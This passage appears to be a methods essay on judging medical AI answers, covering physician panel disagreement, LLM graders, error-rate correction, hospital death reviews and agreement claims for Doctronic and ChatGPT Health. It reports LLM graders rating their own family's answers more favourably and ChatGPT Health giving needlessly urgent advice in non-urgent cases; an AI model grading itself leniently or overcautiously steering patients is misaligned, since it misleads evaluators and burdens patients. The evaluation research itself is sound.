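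The error rate is more sensitive to which physician does the review. The 2.4% amounts to a variance of 0.0043 between physicians, or a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points. The average physician judged a criterion unmet 23% of the time, so one who was a standard deviation stricter would have done so about 30% of the time. If one doctor reviews one version of a system and another reviews the next, the change of doctor alone could produce a difference that large. Averaging three doctors' ratings reduces the standard deviation to about 3.8 points. These physicians applied the same written criteria, so doctors who score on a general impression may differ more. In the delusion study, one of the four raters gave noticeably higher scores than the other three on the main rating. Weighted kappa was about 0.69 between that rater and the others, but at least 0.91 among the other three.

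Adding reviewers improves reliability much more than replacing them, because most of the disagreement is specific to particular answers and partly cancels out when investigators combine judgements. If one reviewer's reliability is 0.38, the Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.65 for three reviewers, 0.75 for five and 0.81 for seven. The small panels in most published studies therefore can't reliably identify which answers were bad, even if their estimate of the overall error rate is about right.

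Investigators can also reduce the disagreement. Other physicians had labelled some of the HealthBench conversations by whether they contained uncertainty and what kind. The reviewing physicians disagreed on 28.0% of the cases where a fact was missing or the question was ambiguous, and 13.2% of those where nothing was uncertain. Where medicine had no settled answer, they disagreed on only 13.4%, which is surprising because many people would expect doctors to disagree most about those questions. Perhaps they agreed that a good answer should admit the uncertainty.

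When a question leaves out facts, it is safer to keep the question as it is and say in the rubric how a good answer handles the gap, for instance by asking how long the pain has lasted. Adding the missing facts would make the questions less like the ones patients really ask. Changing the rubric won't remove most of the disagreement, because the labels explained only about 3% of it.

Nobody knows how much of the remaining disagreement comes from physicians being inconsistent with themselves, because no physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies of atypical breast tissue and agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Investigators can measure this consistency by mixing about 30 answers that a reviewer has already judged into her work a few weeks later. If she often changes her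 mind, a second reading is useful even when she does it herself. If she is consistent but differs from her colleagues, they probably disagree about what a good answer requires, and a discussion or a clearer criterion would help more.

### Automated graders as extra reviewers

Having seven doctors rate each answer would be too expensive for most reviews. A language model can grade thousands of answers overnight, so investigators increasingly have a small panel of doctors rate a sample and use a model to grade the rest. This is reasonable if they first test the model on the doctors' sample and compare how well it agrees with the doctors to how well the doctors agree with one another.

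MedQADE compared each physician with the majority view of the other nine, which gave a mean kappa of 0.709. This is higher than the 0.612 between pairs of physicians because one person's quirks affect a majority view less. The study then compared nine graders with the majority view of all ten physicians. In March 2026 the best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 (95% interval 0.619 to 0.754). It agreed with the panel about as well as a typical physician did, though the interval is wide enough that it could be noticeably worse. The worst, Gemma 3 4B, reached 0.327, so a finding that language models can grade answers is little evidence about any particular model.

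Combining several graders barely helped. The researchers tried every group of one, three, five or seven of the seven better graders, and the best group raised kappa by only 0.001 over Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though they chose and scored that group on the same data. A majority vote should have done clearly better if the graders were about equally good and their mistakes were unrelated, so the small gain suggests that they tended to make the same mistakes, or that the weaker graders outvoted the best one when it was right.

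Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) checked graders against two separate groups of physicians in *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese test from the technology company Alibaba. The full test has 2,500 cases, each with 30 yes/no criteria. One group had 90 physicians, mostly residents still in training, and the other had 45 more senior physicians. Both groups judged the same answers by 11 models to 250 of the cases, which gave 82,500 pairs of judgements.

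Zheng and colleagues report macro-F1 rather than kappa. F1 for "fail" is twice the number of answers that both sides fail, divided by the sum of the two sides' failures. F1 for "pass" is calculated the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. In the family doctors' table, F1 is 4/12 for failures and 180/188 for passes, so macro-F1 is 0.65. The same ratings give a kappa of 0.29, which sounds much worse. When the two sides pass about the same share of answers, kappa is close to 2 × macro-F1 − 1, so a macro-F1 of 0.5 means agreement no better than chance.

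| Comparison in ClinConsensus | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| One group of physicians with the other | 0.772 |
| GPT-5.1 with the physicians | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training on physicians' judgements | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training on physicians' judgements | 0.826 |

The physicians' average of 0.772 across the 11 models corresponds to a kappa of about 0.54. Agreement was lowest, at about 0.71 on the same measure, for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one case, a patient with diabetes had chest tightness, near-fainting and high blood pressure. The two groups agreed almost completely about Grok 4.1 Fast's answer and hardly at all about Claude Opus 4.6's. Claude's answer gave sensible but general advice, and the physicians differed over whether this met criteria that required specific instructions, such as when to call for emergency help. Investigators could prevent some of these disputes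 by stating in the criterion whether implied advice counts.

The trained version of Qwen3-8B agreed with the physicians more closely than the two groups agreed with each other. This is an impressive result for a small model, but Zheng and colleagues may have made the test too easy. They trained the model on judgements of answers by 12 models and tested it on answers by 11 others, but they don't say whether the cases were also different. If the cases were the same, the grader had already learned how physicians applied the same criteria to the same patients. A stricter test would use new cases as well as new models.

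HealthBench also uses macro-F1. Borgohain and Mariathas report that its grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709 against the physicians, while physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme. The grader performs about as well as the physicians on this measure partly because the physicians agree so little with one another.

### Weaker checks of a grader

Many papers check their graders in ways that are much easier to pass. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) compared a grader with five clinicians on ten hospital cases and counted scores within two points of each other on a ten-point scale as agreement. A grader and a clinician who both picked scores from 7 to 10 at random would agree about 88% of the time by this rule. On one aspect, the grader and the clinicians gave every output the same score, which made a correlation impossible to calculate.

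*Beyond the Individual* (2026) reports correlations of 0.664 to 0.862 between a grader's scores and physicians' scores on one of its two sets of cases. As with correlations between two doctors' scores, these show that the grader ranked the outputs in a similar order to the physicians, but not whether it gave much higher scores. A similar ranking is enough to decide which of two systems is better, but it can't support a claim about how often either one is wrong.

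A check can also show high agreement but rely on graders without the right expertise. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI assistants that work with patients' records and found that GPT-5.4-mini agreed with human graders on 95.37% of 3,864 criteria. The model being graded, GLM-5, met about 70% of the criteria, so kappa would be close to 0.9. But the human graders were researchers with experience in clinical AI and language processing, and all the answers came from GLM-5. Such graders can tell whether an answer quotes the right blood test, but their agreement is weaker evidence for the 1,434 criteria about clinical interpretation.

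Comparing a grader with human agreement is a weak test when the humans barely agree. *MedSkillAudit* (2026), which audits add-on skills for AI agents in medical research, had two experts score 74 skills and found an ICC of 0.300 between them. It still suggests that an automated system could credibly stand in for one expert in a first round of checks if it differs from the experts about as much as they differ from each other. A grader could meet that condition and still be nearly useless for telling good skills from bad ones. It would be better to improve the rubric before testing the grader.

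Small human samples can also make a grader look better. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of language models matched expert panels more closely than a second human panel did, but the second panel rescored only 30 cases, compared with 300 for the jury.

### How graders differ from the doctors they replace

A grader can match doctors on agreement and still give a very different error rate. In ClinConsensus, GPT-5.1's macro-F1 was almost the same as the physicians', but it judged that only 36.9% of the criteria were met, while the two groups of physicians judged that 51.0% and 54.3% were. Using it in place of the physicians would have lowered the reported scores by 14 to 17 points. Rankings were more stable, since GPT-5.1 and the trained Qwen grader shared four of their top five models. Investigators should therefore report a grader's overall pass rate alongside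 the doctors' pass rate for the same answers.

The UK AI Security Institute's version of HealthBench, which uses GPT-4o mini as the grader instead of GPT-4.1, also suggests how much the choice of grader can matter. On 250 of the conversations, OpenAI's o3 scored 50.5%, compared with 60% in the original paper. On a harder set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5%, compared with 2% in the original. Other settings may have differed as well, but HealthBench scores from different graders are not comparable.

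Model graders also tend to favour their own answers. In MedQADE, four of the five models that both answered and graded rated their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than graders from other model families did. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, rated its own answers about four points less favourably. Most graders also rated other models from their own family generously. Some of this may be general leniency, because a grader that rates every model generously would show the same gap. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar bias on HealthBench, where Gemma-4B overestimated its own score by nearly 11 points, but no strong bias in the Llama family. A developer that grades its system with its own model could therefore report an improvement that comes from the grader's bias. Using a grader from another company avoids most of this problem.

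Doctors sometimes abstain when they can't judge an answer, but graders rarely do. In MedQADE, the median physician abstained on 2.7% of the answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of the answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine graders abstained on about 0.5% or less overall, and the two that agreed best with the physicians never abstained. Investigators therefore can't rely on a grader's abstentions to identify the difficult answers that a doctor should review. They could instead send a doctor every answer on which two graders from different families disagree, plus a random sample of the others to catch mistakes the graders share.

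A grader trained on doctors' judgements will probably learn to miss the errors those doctors miss. If investigators score the grader by its agreement with the doctors, missing an error that the doctors also missed counts as a success, and catching it counts as a mistake. Investigators can avoid this by testing the grader on answers with planted errors.

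## Settling the right answer and estimating the error rate

In the chest-pain review, two family doctors rated the reply to the man on the stairs acceptable, and the cardiologist rated it unacceptable. To calculate an error rate, the investigators have to count that reply as right or wrong, or report the disagreement itself. The same three doctors' ratings can produce very different error rates depending on the rule for handling disagreements.

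### Five ways to settle a label

Suppose the cardiologist is right that two weeks is too long to wait. If the investigators give each answer to one of the three doctors at random, they have a one-in-three chance of recording the error. If they take a majority vote, they will miss it, because the other two doctors will outvote the cardiologist. Voting works well against slips, since two colleagues will usually outvote a doctor who misread a dose. But it also removes correct objections that depend on knowledge only one member has, so a panel with a single specialist can lose the judgements that the specialist was there to provide.

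Discussion lets the cardiologist explain their reasoning, which may persuade the two reviewers who disagree, but a confident manner or a senior title can also sway them. Timothy Hofer and colleagues, who studied doctors' reviews of hospital care, reported in 2000 that discussion between reviewers did not improve reliability. That would make sense if discussion brought the doctors in each pair closer together but led different pairs to opposite answers.

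Many investigators have two doctors rate each answer and send only the disagreements to a senior colleague. This saves the senior doctor's expensive time and works well when that doctor knows more. But if the first two raters are family doctors and both pass a wrong answer, the senior cardiologist never sees it.

The investigators can also report the split in opinion, in this case that one doctor in three failed the reply. The correct objection then stays in the data, although nothing marks it as correct. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, show how much information a yes-or-no label can lose. They were criticising a British plan to count a hospital death as avoidable if reviewers thought there was more than a 50% chance that better care would have prevented it. If 100 deaths each had a 60% chance of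 prevention, better care would have saved about 60 people, but the rule counts all 100 deaths as avoidable. If each had a 20% chance, better care would have saved about 20, but the rule counts none. They recommend multiplying the number of deaths by the average chance of prevention. For AI answers, investigators could ask each doctor how likely an answer is to harm someone who follows it, then average the estimates, though this works only if doctors can estimate such chances.

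A sensible procedure is to collect and save independent ratings, then discuss the split cases and a random sample of the unanimous ones. If the investigators publish the labels from before and after the discussion, readers can see how many changed and in which direction.

### How reviewers' mistakes change the rate

Under any of these rules, doctors will miss some errors and flag some sound answers. If the true error rate is *p*, the rate they report will on average be

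flagged rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a system is wrong 2% of the time, and a doctor checking its answers detects errors with 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Out of 10,000 answers, 200 are wrong, and she flags 140 of them. She also flags 490 of the 9,800 correct answers. She therefore reports an error rate of 6.3%, more than three times the true rate, and only 22% of the answers she flags are wrong.

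The reviewer's false alarms outnumber the errors she catches because there are 49 sound answers for every wrong one. At her rates of misses and false alarms, she will overstate any true error rate below about 14%. Above that, her misses outnumber her false alarms and she will understate the rate, so she would report 31% for a system that is wrong 40% of the time. False alarms also make improvements look smaller. If the developer halves the true rate from 4% to 2%, her reported rate falls only from 7.6% to 6.3%.

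The next table shows what happens if three such doctors work independently and the investigators combine their flags in different ways.

| An answer counts as wrong if | Real errors caught | Sound answers flagged | Reported error rate | Share of flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor reads it and flags it | 70% | 5% | 6.3% | 22% |
| At least one of three flags it | 97% | 14% | 15.9% | 12% |
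| At least two of three flag it | 78% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 69% |
| All three flag it | 34% | 0.01% | 0.7% | 98% |

The majority's estimate of 2.3% is very close to the true error rate, but partly by luck, because its two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. Out of 10,000 answers, the majority misses 43 real errors and wrongly flags 71 correct answers. An engineer who used the list of flagged answers to fix the system would find that almost a third of them were correct.

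A developer could lower the estimated error rate by counting only errors that every reviewer flagged, and a critic could raise it by counting any that at least one reviewer flagged. Investigators should therefore choose the counting rule before they see any ratings.

### Correcting the rate

Investigators who know their reviewers' sensitivity and specificity can work backwards from the flagged rate to the true one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for screening tests:

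*p* = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the doctor above, this gives (0.063 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.013 / 0.65, or 2%.

The correction is exact here only because the example gives the exact sensitivity and specificity. In practice, investigators might estimate sensitivity from 30 planted errors and know only that it lies between 49% and 81%. This uncertainty has little effect, since the corrected rate stays between 1.7% and 3.0%. Uncertainty about specificity matters much more. If the doctor flags 15 of 300 answers known to be sound, her specificity could plausibly be between 92% and 97%, and the corrected rate could range from below zero to nearly 5%. A negative rate means that false alarms alone could explain all her flags.

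When errors are rare, checking the flagged answers is usually better than statistically adjusting the error rate for false alarms. Investigators look up each flagged answer in good sources and drop the false alarms. They also have to recheck a random sample of the answers that passed, because rechecking only the flagged answers can lower the estimated error rate but not raise it.

### When doctors share their mistakes

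The 2.3% figure for the majority also depends on the three doctors making unrelated mistakes. Doctors who learned from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines will often miss the same errors. They may also object to the same correct answers, for instance if a guideline has changed and none of them has read the new version.

If all three doctors made exactly the same mistakes, a majority vote would give an estimate of 6.3%, the same as one doctor alone. If they shared half of their misses and half of their false alarms, the estimate would be about 4.2%, still twice the true rate.

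The correction formula also does not remove a misconception that reviewers share. Investigators need an answer key to measure sensitivity and specificity, and if doctors with the same training write the key, it contains the same mistakes. When cardiologists still believed in routine oxygen for heart attacks, a reviewer who flagged correct advice to withhold it as an error would probably have raised her measured sensitivity, because the key would have listed that advice as an error too.

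### How many hospital deaths were preventable?

Hospital safety researchers faced these problems long before clinicians began reviewing chatbots. They asked doctors to read the records of patients who had died and judge whether better care would have saved them. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine used such studies in *To Err Is Human* to estimate that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, a critique of that estimate, found that the original studies had not formally assessed how reliably doctors judged whether a death was preventable.

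Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer tested this in 2001. They used 383 reviews in which 14 internal medicine specialists assessed 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. The reviewers rated almost a quarter of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6% as probably or definitely preventable, according to *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001). But they rarely agreed on which deaths these were. In almost every case where one doctor said an error had caused the death, most of the other reviewers disagreed (KFF Health News, *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*).

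Hayward and Hofer then adjusted for the variability of the ratings and for how ill the patients already were. They estimated that with optimal care only 0.5% of the patients would have lived for three months or more in good cognitive health. The fall from 6% to 0.5% overstates the effect of reviewer disagreement, because the adjustment for prognosis also excluded some preventable deaths, such as those of patients who would have died of something else a month later.

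*Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford, Hofer and colleagues, 2016) isolated the effect of disagreement by reanalysing the 383 American reviews together with reviews of 191 deaths in British hospitals. A single review had a reliability of 0.23 in the American data and 0.27 in the British data, so roughly three quarters of the variation in ratings was noise. Judging one death with a reliability of 0.8 would take about 12 independent reviews. In the raw American data, 8.6% of reviews rated the death probably or definitely preventable. After the researchers removed the noise statistically, less than 1% of deaths remained in those categories.

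Random variation between reviewers raised the count of preventable deaths because most deaths would typically be rated well below the threshold. If a typical reviewer would give a death a 10% chance of having been preventable, an unusually lenient reviewer can go only 10 points lower, but an unusually strict one can easily go above 50%. A review of a good AI system has the same asymmetry, because there are many sound answers that a strict doctor might fail and few bad ones that a lenient doctor might pass.

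In the same American reviews, the average estimated chance of prevention was 12.4%, which would mean about 12 preventable deaths in every 100 under Abel and Lyratzopoulos's method. One set of reviews can therefore yield less than 1%, 8.6% or about 12%, depending on how the analyst turns opinions into a count. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues argue strongly against treating the doctors' percentages as real probabilities, because doctors estimate such chances poorly and judge care more harshly when they know it ended badly. They would prefer to ask reviewers to rate the quality of care and use the ratings only for comparisons. People who review AI answers usually don't know what happened to the patient, so they avoid this hindsight bias unless investigators add the outcome to the review form.

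Other hospital studies have found similar disagreement. A systematic review by Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) covered 23 studies published between 1985 and 2017 and found that the kappa of a single review of a death ranged from 0.10 to 0.50. At a kappa of 0.35, a hospital would need 8 to 17 reviews of a case before it could confidently impose sanctions or change its procedures based on that case. Training doesn't solve the problem. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, a large English study, reviewers had training, a standard form and access to expert advice, but reliability with two reviewers was only moderate.

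### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

In an Ottawa study, *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (2017), Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues tried to estimate doctors' sensitivity and specificity without knowing which deaths were preventable. Four doctors rated each of 480 deaths on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used latent class analysis, which sorts cases into hidden groups by their pattern of ratings and estimates how well each rating predicts the group. The analysis put 8.4% of the deaths in a group they labelled "possibly preventable". In identifying this group, a single reviewer had a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 99.4%.

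Putting those figures into the formula for the flagged rate gives

0.084 × 25% + 0.916 × 0.6% ≈ 2.6%

In the data, 2.6% of ratings were above 50. This match doesn't confirm the model, because the researchers fitted it to the same ratings, but the model shows how a single reviewer can report far too few cases. These doctors called deaths preventable so rarely that they missed far more preventable deaths than they wrongly reported. Noise can therefore push a rate up or down, and investigators can't tell which without estimating both sensitivity and specificity.

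Investigators could apply the same method to AI answers if at least three doctors rate each one, but it needs a lot of data. Even with 1,920 ratings, the 95% interval for specificity in Ottawa ran from 54.6% to 99.7%. The standard version also assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently, so if they all share a false belief, the model will count it as correct.

### Leape's reply

Lucian Leape, a Harvard physician who had helped write the Institute of Medicine's report, attacked Hayward and Hofer's study in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?* (2001). He considered it unethical to imply that an error counts for less because the patient was going to die anyway. Hayward agreed that errors in such patients matter, and said in the Patient Safety Alert article *New report confirms quality problems are extensive* (2001) that people had paid too much attention to the short-term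 prognosis.

Leape's criticisms of the sample are largely right. Elderly veterans at seven hospitals do not represent all American patients, only 62 of the 111 deaths had more than one review, and 6% of 111 is about seven people. These are good reasons not to extrapolate a national death toll from the 0.5% figure, as newspapers did when they reported that errors killed only 5,000 to 15,000 people a year. But they cast less doubt on the finding that reviewers disagree, which the British and Canadian data confirm.

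He also suspected the reviewers of bias. Most doctors, he wrote, did not want to believe the published death tolls, so some reviewers may have wanted to show that the tolls were too high. The reviews date from the late 1990s, and Hayward said the study began long before the Institute's report, so the reviewers were probably not reacting to its headlines, though they may have known the earlier figures behind it. The same bias could affect doctors who review a chatbot after reading that it will replace them.

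Leape argued that the study's 6% was remarkably close to the 8% in the Harvard Medical Practice Study, one of the main sources for the national estimate, and that this confirmed the high death toll. It would if the two studies had different weaknesses, but both relied on one or two doctors' readings of most records, so the same noise could have raised both figures. The 2016 analysis suggests that noise did raise the 6%.

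Hayward explained the disagreement by saying that many of the supposed errors were differences of opinion about difficult decisions in very sick patients. Many flags on AI answers are probably differences of opinion too. A review form can distinguish "no competent doctor would say this" from "I would have advised something else", and investigators should report the two counts separately.

### When there is something better than a panel

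Investigators can answer some questions without relying on the panel's judgment. If a man has symptoms when he climbs stairs, a heart clinic can check whether his arteries are narrowed, and a blood test can show whether he is anaemic. But no test can show whether he should have waited two weeks or one day to be seen. Following him up doesn't settle this either, because most people who take a small risk come to no harm. Even if he waits two weeks and stays well, the advice may still have been too risky. Questions of urgency, tone and how much to tell a patient will usually need a panel.

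A biopsy diagnosis depends on the judgment of the person who reads it. In 2015, Joann Elmore and colleagues reported that 115 American pathologists who read breast biopsies agreed with an expert panel's diagnosis in 75.3% of readings. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancer. All three panel members had initially agreed on only 75% of the cases, so some readings counted as wrong may have been better than the panel's. Errors in a panel's diagnoses limit what a study can show about an AI system's accuracy. If a panel is right 90% of the time, a perfect system would score only 90% against it, while a system that copied the panel's mistakes would score 100%.

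Regulators have dealt with this in medical imaging. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers software that marks possible abnormalities on scans and X-rays. It is not binding and doesn't cover chatbots, but most of its advice on what it calls "truthing" applies to them equally well. It asks developers to justify their reference standard, which might be a biopsy, a laboratory test, a later examination or the judgement of clinicians. If clinicians set the standard, the developer should report:

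- how many there were, with their qualifications and experience
- what instructions and criteria they had
- what information about each patient they saw
- how the developer combined their interpretations and dealt with inconsistencies between them.

The guidance also says that the clinicians who set the standard should not take part in the test of the software. Most reviews of chatbots break this rule.

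The FDA also warns of verification bias, which arises when investigators establish the truth for only some patients and base the results on those patients. This could happen in a chatbot review if investigators looked up the right answer only where reviewers disagreed.

### An AI that matches doctors 99.2% of the time

Developers sometimes skip the reference standard and report how often their AI agrees with doctors. Doctronic's AI system interviews patients by text and writes a diagnosis and a treatment plan. Deseret News (2026) reported that the company had given Utah's regulators a comparison of 500 urgent-care cases in which the AI's treatment plan matched the physicians' 99.2% of the time.

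Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, who all own shares in Doctronic, reported the 99.2% figure in *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (2025). They studied 500 consecutive online visits from the first week of March 2025. Each patient typed answers to the AI and then had a video visit with a clinician. OpenAI's GPT-4, since superseded, compared the two sets of notes and judged the treatment plans compatible in 496 cases (99.2%). The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 405 cases (81%).

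"Compatible" was a generous standard. In one published example, a 41-year-old woman had a sore throat. The AI gave a virus as the most likely cause and suggested antibiotics only if a test confirmed strep, a bacterial infection. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep, and decided to treat the mother for it. The grader counted the two plans as a match.

The clinicians were also not independent of the AI, because they received its notes before each visit. For the plan in the sore-throat case, the clinician wrote only that they had reviewed the "plan of care from intake" with the patient, apparently meaning the AI's plan. The study recorded a match whenever a clinician adopted the AI's suggestion, whether or not it was right.

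One physician then reread the cases in which the top diagnoses differed. Hayat and colleagues count 97 of these, although 405 matches out of 500 leave 95. The physician judged the AI's note better in 35 cases and the clinician's in nine. In 36 the two diagnoses were really the same, and in 17 the physician could not decide. The physician could recognise the AI's notes by their style, which makes this result in the AI's favour less reliable. Doctronic's announcement, *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians*, says that the evaluators didn't know which notes came from which source, but this was true only of GPT-4, one of the evaluators, and not of the physician. The physician was also not asked to check the diagnoses on which the AI and the clinician agreed, so the study would have missed any mistake they shared.

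Hayat and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and write that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy". But they also conclude that the AI can produce an accurate diagnosis and a safe plan in virtually all cases, which doesn't follow from agreement alone.

The AI's plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. If matching plans are equally good, the two can differ in quality in at most 0.8% of cases. So if the clinicians' plans were right 95% of the time, the AI's were right between 94.2% and 95.8% of the time, and if the clinicians' were right only 60% of the time, the AI's were right between 59.2% and 60.8% of the time. The agreement rate is consistent with either case, so it doesn't establish how accurate the AI is. It does rule out a large advantage for the AI, because a system much better than clinicians would have to disagree with them often.

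To show that an AI outperforms doctors, investigators have to score both against a separate reference. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), the first diagnosis from the AI system Doctorina matched the reference diagnosis in 82.0% of cases and physicians' did in 57.0%, a gap of 25 percentage points (95% interval 17.7 to 32.7). This is evidence that Doctorina diagnosed better if the reference diagnoses are correct and the method of setting them didn't favour the AI.

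Low agreement with physicians doesn't show that an AI is bad either. UCSF CODEX's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality* summarises a 2025 study of 461 visits to a Cedars-Sinai urgent-care clinic. A different AI system's recommendations matched the physicians' in 56.8% of cases. In the rest, the AI's recommendations were rated higher 64% of the time.

### Agreement on prescription renewals in Utah

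Utah has since let Doctronic's AI handle prescription renewal requests, in a pilot that began in January 2026 with doctors reviewing every case. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the first five months of results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a doctor, and the doctors considered 69% of these referrals appropriate and the rest overcautious. Overall, they agreed with about 85% of its decisions. The most important figure for safety is the 9% of recommended renewals where the doctor wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result.

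*Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that agreement rose from 91% to 97% after a secondary review. The review may well have resolved some unreasonable objections. But if it covered only the cases where the first doctor had disagreed with the AI, agreement could not have fallen, however many bad renewals that doctor had approved.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, and the state has started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's slides, *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This comparison is more useful than a bare percentage, but it can't show that the renewals were safe. The doctors judged each request from information the AI had gathered, so they had little chance of noticing a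 side effect it had failed to ask about. In July 2026, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reported that the company expected to move soon to renewals without a doctor's review.

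## Comparing clinician review with controlled studies

The agreement rates from Utah can't show whether patients fared worse when the AI handled their renewals, because they include no comparison with patients whose doctors handled renewals alone. Controlled studies compare results with an answer key or with the results of people who don't use the system.

### A vignette test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested how well it judged urgency. The main test ran from 9 to 11 January, when the product used GPT-5 mini in its "thinking" mode.

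The team wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variants, producing 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race and gender, whether the vignette included a remark that might sway the system, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. Every prompt asked for one letter: A to stay at home, B to see a doctor within weeks, C to see one within 24 to 48 hours, or D to go to the emergency department now.

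Three physicians independently used published guidelines to choose the right letter for each vignette, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.90. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring letters. The well-known results come from the other half, where only one letter was right for each vignette.

| Right answer | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
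|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The physicians worked from the cases and the guidelines, so ChatGPT Health's explanations could not influence their judgments. One vignette described a 36-year-old with asthma who was still wheezing after 12 hours and four uses of an inhaler. ChatGPT Health usually pointed out that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A reviewer who read that explanation first might well have accepted it.

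The 52% failure rate for emergencies comes from only two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), so it can't establish how often ChatGPT Health fails in emergencies generally. ChatGPT Health gave the wrong letter in 28 of 32 asthma responses and five of 32 ketoacidosis responses. All 64 responses were to variants of two scenarios, and a peer reviewer of the paper rightly objected that the researchers had not really tested the system 960 times.

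In response to the reviewers, the team added four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Across all six emergencies, the failure rate would be 17%. This figure is no better as a general estimate, because it depends just as much on which emergencies the researchers picked. The extra tests also date from 27 January, when OpenAI may have been running a different version. The study does show that ChatGPT Health could recognise an emergency with unmistakable signs and still underrate one that was developing.

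The 65% figure for non-urgent cases comes from four scenarios. ChatGPT Health was too cautious in 95% of responses when it had only symptoms and history, and in 34% when it also had test results or examination findings. For a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, it recommended more care than the physicians did in 31 of 32 responses. Many doctors who could not examine the patient would probably also recommend more care.

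The variants are the strongest part of the design. In vignettes with two acceptable answers, ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted in 3.3% of responses without the swaying remark and 13.3% with it. The prompts were otherwise identical, so the remark must have caused most of the shifts. Doctors reviewing real conversations could not have established this, because patients whose friends tell them not to worry may also have milder symptoms.

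ChatGPT Health's stated confidence did not help identify its mistakes. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and that small difference disappeared when the researchers compared responses to the same vignette. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) similarly reports that chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 cases where they underrated a psychiatric emergency.

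### Is this how people use the product?

OpenAI's spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said it built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The study's prompt did rule out follow-up questions, because it instructed ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask something first.

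The paper's peer reviewers had raised the same objection. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that their vignettes were complete and well organised, so the system was unlikely to do better with the vaguer messages patients write. Neither side had tested its prediction.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) did so in part in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they tested six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on one variant of each of the 60 vignettes, using four formats. The table shows how often the models underrated the asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

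| How the case was written | How the model had to answer | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 20.8% |

OpenAI is therefore right that the format has a large effect, but the more natural formats gave worse results on these cases. This is partly because of the scoring, in which two language models converted each free-text answer into a letter. Every answer they scored as not urgent enough had still told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Many also gave conditional advice, such as going to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading was high. That is good advice for someone with a meter who will use it straight away. Whether it is safe for everyone else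 depends on what they do next, which no single-message test can measure.

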